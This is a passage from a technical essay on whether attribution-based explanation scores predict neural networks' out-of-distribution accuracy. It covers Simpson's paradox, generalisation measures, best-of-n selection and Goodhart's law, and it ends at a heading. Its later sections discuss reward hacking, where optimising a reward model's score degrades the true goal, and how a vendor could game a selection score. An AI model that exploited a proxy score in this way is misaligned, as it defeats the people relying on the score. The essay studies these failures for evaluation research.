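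The same problem occurs in medical networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between networks on these images than on images from familiar cameras, even after allowing for the smaller number of images (p = 0.007).

If a shortcut works so well on the training data that every network learns it, all the networks fail in the same way, and a study of them would find no correlation even with an excellent score. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and give the example of surgical ink around skin lesions that doctors already suspected of being cancerous. The most informative population is one whose networks have nearly equal ordinary accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, like the 270 bracket networks.

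### A correlation that comes from the architecture

Suppose a developer trains three networks with each of two architectures and obtains these results.

| Architecture | Explanation score | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 60% |
| A | 0.3 | 58% |
| A | 0.4 | 56% |
| B | 0.7 | 80% |
| B | 0.8 | 78% |
| B | 0.9 | 76% |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With sᵢ as the score of network i, aᵢ as its accuracy, and s̄ and ā as the averages (0.55 and 68), it is

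r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²) = 14.2 / √(0.415 × 616) ≈ 0.89

The squared rank differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 96/210 ≈ 0.54. Both figures make the score look useful, but within each architecture accuracy drops by two points for every 0.1 rise in the score, so both correlations are exactly −1.

The score correlates with accuracy only because architecture B has higher values of both. Ranking by score gives the right order for all nine pairs that mix the architectures, but the wrong order for all six pairs within an architecture. A developer who had already settled on B and used the score to choose a network would deploy the one with 76% accuracy instead of the one with 80%. Someone who always ranked B above A and tossed a coin for pairs within an architecture would get 12 of the 15 pairs right on average, compared with nine for the score.

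Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in real networks. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined about 150 networks from a competition to predict how well networks do on new data. One of their measures, Alpha, describes the distribution of the eigenvalues of each layer's weights, and in their theory better networks should have lower values. A set of 54 networks followed this trend at each depth (number of layers), but when they pooled the depths, better networks had higher values. A measure based on the largest eigenvalue showed the expected trend in the pooled data but mostly the wrong one at a fixed depth. Pooling can therefore hide a useful score as well as make a misleading one look good.

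Comparing networks within each architecture would expose the problem in the example, but differences in training can cause it too. The amount of pretraining, the learning rate and the variety of training images may all affect both a network's score and its OOD accuracy. A study therefore has to check the correlation within groups of networks that share these settings, or at least show that the score improves on a prediction made from the settings alone.

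### Attributions from different classes of model

The class of model can also affect the attributions directly. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested whether models that give the same answers also have similar attributions. The study trained five models on each of 24 tabular datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, such as medical records and credit applications. Four were different kinds of tree-based model, which divide the cases by a series of thresholds, and the fifth was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The study kept the test cases on which all five models agreed, 68.3% on average, and compared how each pair of models ranked the features by SHAP attribution.

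Across 93,510 comparisons, rank correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. It was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. For defendants whom both models rated as high risk in records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, a tree-based model gave the most attribution to prior convictions (38%), while the logistic regression gave the most to age (42%).

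A smaller comparison added neural networks.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana's explanation is that some classes can represent interactions between features and others can't. In a linear model, the SHAP attribution of feature j is

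Rⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight. The values of the other features make no difference. In a tree-based model, the effect of a person's education can depend on their experience, so its attribution can change with experience too. More data wouldn't remove this difference.

The evidence that model class causes the whole gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs is weaker than the study suggests. In its main control, which trained models on identical data, the correlation was 1.000 between XGBoost models with different seeds and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But the seed has almost no effect under XGBoost's default settings, so the control probably compared each model with a copy of itself. The study also used an exact version of SHAP for trees and an approximate one for logistic regression, so the attribution method changed along with the model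 class. With LIME, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 on five of the datasets.

Even so, the results are a reason not to compare explanation scores across model classes without calibration. A threshold that separates reliable from unreliable tree-based models may be uninformative for neural networks. Restricting the comparison to neural networks doesn't solve the problem, because their attributions disagreed with each other almost as often as with those of other classes.

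This disagreement affects some scores more than others. For example, two models can rank the features differently and still have the same Gini index. The disagreement may also be informative, because a tree-based model and a linear one with different attributions may well behave differently when conditions change. Thackshanaramana matched the models' answers only on ordinary test cases and did not test them under changed conditions, so the study doesn't show whether the differences in attribution are noise or early signs of different OOD behaviour.

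### The precedent of generalisation measures

Researchers have already tried to predict a network's performance from a single number, mostly its performance on new data from the same conditions as the training data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared how well 40 such measures predicted the generalisation gap across more than 10,000 networks. This gap is the difference between a network's error on test data and its error on training data. In the main experiment, they gave seven training settings three values each and trained a network on a collection of small photographs with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations.

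They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of networks:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

In the example with architectures A and B, τ is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. A setting such as depth could produce this kind of correlation on its own, so Jiang and colleagues also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting. For each setting, they averaged the results over the values of the other settings, and then they averaged across all seven settings. A measure consisting only of the network's depth would have had an overall τ of 0.362, but only 0.11 after this correction.

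The correction changed how some measures compared, but others failed with or without it. A measure based on the largest singular value of each layer comes from a mathematical bound on the generalisation gap, but its τ was −0.537 overall and −0.434 after correction. Networks with worse scores on this measure therefore tended to have smaller gaps. The best measures used sharpness, which describes how easily small changes to the weights raise the error on the training data. One version had a τ of 0.484 overall and 0.516 after correction, and its τ was positive for all seven settings.

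Jiang and colleagues also included simple baselines. They stopped training at almost the same loss for every network, because otherwise the training loss alone could predict the generalisation gap. Even the small differences in loss that remained had a corrected τ of 0.147, nearly three times that of the total size of the weights (0.052). Without this baseline, researchers could conclude that a measure explains generalisation when it only reflects how long training ran.

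An average over controlled comparisons can still hide failures. Suppose the three networks in each architecture of the example differ only in weight decay. Changing only the architecture gives τ = 1, and changing only weight decay gives τ = −1. The score is always right about architecture and always wrong about weight decay, but a reader who saw only the average of 0 would conclude that it is useless for both. With more settings, the average can be high even if the score always fails on one of them.

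Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked for such failures directly. They tested 24 of the measures on pairs of training recipes that differed in one setting, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks on each recipe with different seeds, which gave 100 pairs of networks for each pair of recipes. They then counted how often each measure put the two networks in the wrong order, making more than 1.6 million comparisons.

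Every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of recipes. For example, some measures based on the size of the weights grew when small, shallow networks had more training data, even though the error on new data fell. These failures were rare enough that a good average could hide them.

Dziugaite and colleagues also found that many comparisons were unreliable. If the average gaps of two recipes differ by less than the variation between seeds, their order is mostly luck, and a study that includes such pairs measures noise. After the researchers removed these pairs, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between narrower and wider networks remained.

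Judging a score by its worst case is harsh, because one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail it. A developer who changes only the seed also doesn't need a score that can compare networks of different depths. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory can be limited in scope, and they report how each measure did on 90% of the comparisons as well as on the worst. Their networks also differed from those of Jiang and colleagues, most of which used dropout (randomly switching off units during training), so not every difference between the two studies' results is a contradiction. A score's results apply only to the population of networks that researchers tested, and researchers need to say where in that population the score failed.

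A leading measure can fail in a new population of networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) later tested improved versions of sharpness on larger and more modern networks. Among 56 transformers with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness mainly followed training settings such as the learning rate, which improved generalisation in some experiments and harmed it in others. In several cases, sharper networks had lower error on out-of-distribution data, the opposite of what supporters of the measure expected.

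A measure can also change while the network's performance stays almost the same. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along the routes through the network. Reducing the learning rate of one standard optimiser from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to more than 100,000 on small training sets, with little effect on test error. They recommend that anyone proposing a measure report how it responds to such changes. They agree that a measure ought to respond to training choices, since these can alter what a network learns, but want it to stay stable when the predictions and test error are stable.

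Some of this instability arises because the weights in many networks can grow without changing any answer. Attribution shares avoid one version of this problem, because doubling the network's output doubles every gradient and leaves the shares the same. The shares could still change with other harmless details of training, so explanation scores need the same check.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on measures that use only a trained network and its training data. When the network could fit far more patterns than the data can distinguish, no such measure can accurately estimate the network's error on new data for every training method and every data source. An accurate measure needs assumptions about one or the other. Predicting OOD accuracy is no easier in general, because it includes the case with no shift.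 An explanation score might still work well for a particular type of network and shift, but only tests on that combination can establish this.

### Fixing the score and testing it on new networks

Combining five attribution methods, three measures of spread and four image resolutions gives 60 ways to compute an explanation score. If none of the 60 scores predicted anything and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Real scores overlap, so the chance is lower, but the best of 60 would still look better than it is. Researchers therefore have to choose the formula, the attribution method, the images and the expected direction of the relationship before they see any OOD results. If they need OOD results to choose a setting, they can choose it on one group of networks and run the test on another.

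The score also has to improve on what a developer already knows. If v is a network's accuracy on ordinary test data and s its explanation score, researchers can fit

predicted OOD accuracy = b₀ + b₁·v + b₂·s

on some networks and compare its errors on other networks with those of the same formula without s. A fuller version would add the architecture and the training settings. In the example with A and B, adding the architecture would turn b₂ negative and reveal that higher scores go with lower accuracy.

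The other networks must be meaningfully new. A random split usually puts near-copies on both sides, so holding out a whole architecture or training method is better. With the bracket networks, the choice of split determined whether the attention head or the training settings predicted better. The test must also hold out whole shifts, because a relationship can exist on one task and not on another, as Viviano and colleagues found when they moved from synthetic pictures to X-rays.

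Testing each network on more images makes its accuracy more precise but adds no networks. For a Pearson correlation r among n independent networks, researchers can calculate an approximate confidence interval by converting r to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.5 among 12 networks has a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.83, so it could easily be due to chance. Among 48 networks, the interval is 0.25 to 0.69. Both intervals assume independent networks.

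Thackshanaramana's results show how much the choice of unit matters. Resampling the individual comparisons gives a narrow 95% interval, from 0.257 to 0.265, for the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs. But the share of comparisons below 0.5 varied so much between datasets that it was reported as 35.4% ± 31 percentage points. Someone with a new dataset needs to know about this variation between datasets, and more comparisons on the old datasets would not reduce it.

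These requirements overlap with the three conditions that Lee and colleagues set for treating interpretability as a form of evaluation. Its claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove them wrong. They must also be reproducible across training runs and kinds of input, and predictive of what will happen under untested conditions. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that responds to sentences about doctors, where every doctor in the training data is male. The neuron could represent doctors or men, and no sentence from the training data can show which. A sentence about a female doctor could, because the two interpretations predict different responses to it.

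Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three conditions. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive, and attention as meeting none of the conditions. But a specific claim can do better than its family's general rating. Li and colleagues' claim about hierarchical heads, for example, was both falsifiable and predictive. It therefore makes more sense to apply the conditions to each score and population than to a whole family such as attribution or attention.

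### Rare and severe failures

Even a score that passes all these tests may predict only average accuracy. Suppose one network makes 50 harmless errors in 1,000 cases, while another makes 39 harmless errors and one that kills a patient. The second is more accurate (96% against 95%), so a score that tracked accuracy perfectly would rank it higher.

Rare failures need a different test because an ordinary one may not contain any. If a network fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs, the probability of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent test inputs is

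(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A developer would therefore see no failures about 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need 2,995 inputs, all drawn from the conditions in which the model will be used.

The shortage of failures also makes it hard to test a score. Among networks that all fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs, a test with 1,000 inputs would show no failures for 37%, one for another 37%, and two or more for the rest. These differences are due to chance, so no score could predict them. The same test can also miss real differences, since a network that fails three times as often would show no more failures than one of these in about 22% of comparisons. A low correlation between a score and the observed failures could therefore mean that the score is useless or that the test was too small.

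Targeted tests need fewer inputs than random sampling to find rare failures. Suppose that 1 in 500 patients has an unusual implant and the network fails on half of them, so it fails on 1 in 1,000 patients overall. A random sample of 1,000 patients would contain one failure on average, while 100 patients with the implant would produce about 50. D'Amour and colleagues describe several tests of this kind. Some compare performance between groups of patients, and others change one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

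Small groups still give uncertain results. When D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks that classify skin conditions, accuracy for two groups of skin types seemed to vary more between networks than overall accuracy did. Chance could easily explain the extra variation for one group (437 images, p = 0.29). It was a less likely explanation for the other (798 images, p = 0.03), though the researchers call this result exploratory.

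A targeted test also measures only how often the network fails on the chosen cases, so the developer must know how often those cases occur to estimate the overall failure rate. More importantly, somebody must suspect the implant before anyone can collect cases from patients who have one. An explanation score would be most valuable for predicting failures that nobody suspects, but researchers can check whether it predicts them only after they have found enough of these failures to count.

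## Using a score to choose among trained models

A hospital that has trained fifty networks to recognise enlarged hearts could deploy the one with the highest explanation score. This procedure, called best-of-n selection, affects which network the hospital uses but not how the networks were trained.

Choosing among trained networks limits the harm a bad score can do. If a fraction p of trained networks has a certain fault, the chance that at least one of n independent candidates has it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. If one network in 10,000 has the fault, the highest-scoring of 50 has it at most 0.5% of the time, even if the score always ranks faulty networks first. Training on the score has no such limit, because it can make a rare fault common. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, draws the same distinction for language models. Selection returns only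 answers that the original model already produces, while training can bring out behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown. But Wahi adds that staying close to the original model does not guarantee safety, since faulty behaviour may also be close to it. If 5% of networks have the fault, np is 2.5 for 50 candidates, and since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, the limit gives no protection.

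### When selection helps

Let s be a network's score and y its safety, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

y = r·s + √(1 − r²)·z

where z is a standard normal variable independent of s. Choosing the highest s does not favour any value of z, so the average z of the chosen network is 0 and its average safety is

r·m(n)

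Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables: 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and about 2.2 for 48.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* reports correlations for 48 networks on PACS, which give a sense of scale. OOD accuracy stands in for safety, and RSA, like CKA, compares internal activity. The last two columns are calculated as if the networks were independent and the rank correlations were ordinary ones. The second simplification makes little difference for normally distributed data.

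| Measure | Correlation | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Chance that the chosen network is worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 2.0 | under 1% |
| Source validation accuracy | 0.73 | 1.6 | 2% |
| CKA | 0.58 | 1.3 | 7% |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.3 | 38% |

Even a weak correlation helps a little on average. But a developer who switched from validation accuracy to the circuit score would gain only about 0.3 standard deviations, not 2.0.

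The chosen network is also less far above average in safety than in score. With r = 0.58, a network that scores 2.2 standard deviations above average is only about 1.3 standard deviations above average in safety. This shortfall grows with n, but under these assumptions the expected gain in safety does too, although each added candidate helps less. Doubling the gain from 48 networks would take more than 100,000 networks.

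### When selection favours unsafe networks

Now suppose that only 95% of the candidates behave this way, with r = 0.8. The other 5% have a safety of −2 but a score of 3 for a different reason. If the score is the Gini index, for example, they might be networks that rely on a small metal marker and therefore have very concentrated attributions.

The score still looks useful overall. The candidates' average score is 0.15 and their average safety is −0.10, so the covariance is

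0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 3 × (−2) − 0.15 × (−0.10) = 0.475

The variances are 1.3775 and 1.14, so the correlation is 0.475/√(1.3775 × 1.14) ≈ 0.38. A developer who put this correlation into the formula for the normal case would expect the highest-scoring of 50 models to be about 0.85 standard deviations safer than average.

In fact, an unsafe network wins whenever the sample contains at least one and no ordinary network scores above 3. An ordinary network does so with probability 0.00135, so the chance of choosing an unsafe one is

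(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99865)ⁿ − (0.95 × 0.99865)ⁿ

| Candidates | Chance of choosing an unsafe network | Average safety of the chosen network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 40% | −0.04 |
| 50 | 87% | −1.44 |

Average safety rises until n = 4, then falls, and from n = 11 it is lower than for a random pick. But the chance of picking an unsafe network rises from the start, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid such networks would do better with a random pick than with even the best-scoring of two.

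With far more candidates, the chance of choosing an unsafe network comes back down in this example, to 28% at n = 1,000, because some ordinary network usually scores above 3. This improvement depends on how high the unsafe networks score. If they scored 5, it would take about 2.5 million candidates for an ordinary network to have an even chance of outscoring them.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

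Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The normal case is an example of one of them, regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a large error that inflates it. They argue that no imperfect measure can avoid this.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with the example of picking basketball players by height alone, but calls it the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Multiplying every score by r, the correlation between score and safety, gives a realistic estimate of safety. If all the scores are equally reliable, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged. If some are noisier, for instance because the developer computed them from fewer images, they need a larger discount, which can change the choice.

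The mixture is an example of extremal Goodhart, where the relationship seen among typical candidates no longer holds at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen because a simplified formula is accurate only in the range where people checked it, or because a different process takes over beyond some point. The mixture is an example of the second, because most networks that score 3 or more do so by relying on the marker. Discounting every score by the same factor would not help.

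Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. For example, if a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, their scores on two tests may both rise while the correlation between the tests weakens. Training a network to produce a better attribution map can have the same effect, unlike selection alone.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the score that another person uses to choose. If a company knows that a hospital will buy the network with the highest explanation score, it can train thousands of networks and offer only the top scorer. A hospital that receives five offers may not realise that it is in effect selecting from thousands of networks.

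### Errors that break the link

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law mostly concerns how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the measure as the goal plus an independent error and calculate the correlation between measure and goal among the top-ranked fraction of candidates. If both goal and error are normally distributed, this correlation approaches zero very slowly as the fraction shrinks. If the goal has a maximum and the error is heavy-tailed (huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution), the correlation can become negative. An extreme score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very safe network.

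For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1). Even with r = 0.99, this is the top 14%, while taking the best of 48 selects roughly the top 2%. The rule is only a rough guide, since they derived it for small errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting available. The system is invented, but it shows that choosing the top candidate on a measure can give a result far below the best available, even when the measure correlates at 0.8 with the goal.

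Choosing networks with higher scores can still give safer networks even if the score correlates less strongly with safety among the top scorers. For example, if score and safety are jointly normal with r = 0.8, the correlation within the top tenth of scores is only about 0.48, but higher-scoring networks are still safer on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. They prove that it can also occur when the score's error is normally distributed but depends on the goal, so the error doesn't have to be independent of the goal for selection to work.

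Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied selecting options that score above a threshold. If the score's errors are independent of the goal and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average outcome returns to that of a random pick as the threshold rises. With light-tailed independent errors, the outcome keeps improving as long as the goal itself has no maximum. The scores they examined from two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, looked mostly light-tailed. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of the goal.

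Dependence matters because unsafe networks may have more variable scores than safe ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that even normal errors can make selection worse than a random pick if the errors vary most among bad candidates. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this takes effect. They studied correct and incorrect answers from language models, but the same formula applies to safe and unsafe networks. If safe networks have the higher average score (μₛ > μᵤ) and unsafe ones the larger standard deviation (σᵤ > σₛ), the best unsafe score catches up with the best safe score at roughly

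n* = exp((μₛ − μᵤ)² / (2(σᵤ − σₛ)²))

Suppose safe networks score 1 point higher on average than unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for unsafe networks is 1.25, n* is about 3,000, but if it is 1.5, n* is only about 7. Whether it is sensible to choose among fifty networks can therefore depend on a modest difference in spread, which an overall correlation doesn't reveal.

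Many explanation scores have a maximum, such as 1 for the Gini index and the intersection over union, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But selection can fail without heavy-tailed errors, as it did in the mixture example, where no error was larger than about 5. A small group of unsafe networks near the top of the scale is enough to make it fail.

### Experiments with reward models

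The best evidence on the limits of selecting by a score comes from language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its score to choose among answers or to train the language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model so that they could measure the effect of optimising such a score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and recorded the gold score as they optimised the smaller models' scores.

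They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores.

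Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. So training on a score was not always worse than selecting with it. Gao and colleagues also note that regressional Goodhart with normal errors cannot explain the eventual fall in the gold score, so some other mechanism or a different kind of error must have contributed.

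Later studies extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the score. In their theory, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

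√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, and the predicted dependence on M explained at least 95% of the variation in the best achievable gain in nearly every setting. Their model treats the answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, so this supports the derivation for the normal case. It also implies that choosing among more candidates eventually stops helping unless the score itself improves.

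Selecting by score does not always make results worse. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, choosing among up to 32 answers. The answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all involving the same programming task. On that task, though, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers with one reward model lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

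In all these experiments, the candidates are answers, and the score comes from a model trained to predict the outcome. Explanation scores are not trained to predict outcomes, so they might fail sooner, but few developers train thousands of networks to choose from.

Selecting less strictly by score may reduce the risk of reward hacking. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with robots, choosing randomly among 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, rather than always taking the top one. This helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowered the scores of unusual answers. Performance then kept improving as the number of candidates grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell.

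A developer could also use the score only to reject candidates. In the mixture example, discarding the lower-scoring half of a large pool and picking at random from the rest gives an average safety of 0.41, which is higher than best-of-n gives for any n from 1 to 50. The chance of picking an unsafe network is 10%, the same as with best-of-2.

### Repeated selection

Developers usually select in stages. They save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and keep the best one. They then compare training settings (hyperparameters) and finally architectures. If they use the same score each time, keeping the best of ten checkpoints from each of ten runs, and then the best run, amounts to taking the best of 100. In the mixture example, that raises the chance that the chosen network is unsafe from 40% for the best of ten to 87%. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the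 effective number of candidates is usually smaller than the total.

Sampling noise in a score can lead to a poor choice even when the score measures performance directly. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches that choose settings by their error on validation data. In about 10% of cases, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried, though the effect was usually mild. An explanation score has the same sampling noise, and it may also measure something other than safe behaviour.

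*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) warns that the problem may become visible only after many settings have been tried. One suggested remedy is to use a different split of the data for each evaluation, which could keep a network from repeatedly scoring best because the same sample happens to favour it. But a network that relies on the marker would still score highly on every split.

Automated searches often use earlier scores to decide which settings to try next. The score then affects which networks are trained, so p can rise and the limit of np no longer applies. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a similar case, where each generation descends from the candidates selected in the one before. A long search like this is closer to training on the score than to choosing once among finished networks.

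Public leaderboards can have the same effect without anyone planning it. If 200 teams each submit the best of 50 networks, the winner is the best of 10,000. Teams that see their results and resubmit add further rounds of selection, and those that know how the organisers compute the score can optimise for it directly. A developer who picks the winner should therefore count the networks that the teams discarded as well as those on the leaderboard.

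### Measuring the relation among top-ranked models

The result of selection depends mostly on the candidates with the highest scores. Let Q(u) be the average safety of networks at score percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues use the identity

average safety of the best of n = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ gives more weight to the top scores as n grows. With n = 64, the winner comes from about the top 1% of scores half of the time, while an overall correlation mostly describes the other 99%.

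Researchers can estimate this result from a pool of K networks whose safety they have measured. With yⱼ as the safety of the network with the j-th lowest score, and C(a, b) as the number of ways to choose b items from a, the average for the best of n is

Σⱼ yⱼ · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

Suppose that five networks, in order of increasing score, have OOD accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 55%. The rank correlation between score and accuracy is 0.4.

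| Number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the chosen network | 63% | 66% | 64% | 60% | 55% |

Choosing the higher scorer of two networks is better than picking at random, but choosing the top scorer of all five is worse. In practice, five networks would be far too few to trust this pattern.

The correlation among the top-ranked networks can serve as the same kind of warning. In the mixture example, it is 0.38 over all candidates but about −0.79 within the top tenth. A clearly negative value like this is a warning sign, while the drop from 0.8 to 0.48 in the normal case is benign. It also helps to report the average safety of the top group, which shows directly whether high scorers are safer than the rest.

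Both measurements need many networks. The top tenth of a pool of 48 is only about five networks, and if 1% of networks are unsafe high scorers, a pool of 48 contains none of them 62% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to a small top fraction of candidates has little effect on choosing the best of n until n reaches about one divided by that fraction. A test with 48 networks therefore can't show that choosing the best of 500 is safe.

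It is also unclear whether looking only at the top predicts failures better than an ordinary measure of ranking. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, a statistic for the top eighth had an AUROC of 0.983 for identifying where limiting n would help. Overall ranking accuracy had an AUROC of 0.972, and chance could explain the difference. Unlike overall ranking accuracy, the statistic for the top also indicates how large n can safely be. Gui and colleagues checked such a limit by setting it on one half of the data and measuring its benefit on the other.

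All of this requires networks that researchers have already tested for safety. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also needs true outcomes to set n. Yano and colleagues try to avoid this requirement by fitting two normal distributions to the scores alone and assuming that the group with the higher average is correct. That assumption would fail in the mixture example, where the method would mistake the cluster of unsafe networks at a score of 3 for the safe group.

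## Training a model to improve its attribution score

If all fifty of a hospital's networks rely on the metal marker, the hospital can't use a score to find one that doesn't. It could instead add the score to the training loss, so that training improves the attributions as well as the accuracy. Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too. Most of the later disputes are about whether explanations are faithful in this way.

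### The right-reasons loss

Let ŷₙₖ be the network's probability for class k on training example n, and let yₙₖ be 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. People also supply a mask Aₙⱼ, which is 1 where part j of example n should not affect the answer and 0 elsewhere. Ross and colleagues minimise

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term, cross-entropy, rewards right answers. The λ₁ term, the right-reasons penalty, grows with the square of any gradient inside the mask. The λ₂ term is ordinary weight decay on the weights θᵢ.

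The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant parts but is not designed to enlarge them on relevant ones. Even a relevant part should have a small gradient when the network is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

Ross and colleagues take the gradient of log probabilities because this worked best in practice. One advantage is clear with two classes. Let p be the probability of one class and z its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, while the gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of z. At p = 0.999 these factors are about 0.001 and −0.998, so the log version still penalises a confident network that relies on the marker.

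λ₁ is hard to choose because validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so validation accuracy would favour no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy, which meant λ₁ = 1,000 in most of their experiments. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

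Later methods, including two in Viviano and colleagues' X-ray comparison, apply the penalty to other quantities. GradMask takes the gradients of the class outputs instead of the summed log probabilities. ActDiff penalises differences in internal activity and uses no attributions.

For text, the usual explanation loss compares the whole attribution map with the marks, so it rewards attribution to marked words as well as penalising it elsewhere. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* uses

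L = classification loss + λ · average of |Rᵢ − tᵢ|

where Rᵢ is the attribution of word i and tᵢ is its target. If people marked two words of a ten-word review and Rᵢ is an attention weight, the target is 0.5 for each marked word and 0 for the other eight.

### Experiments with known shortcuts

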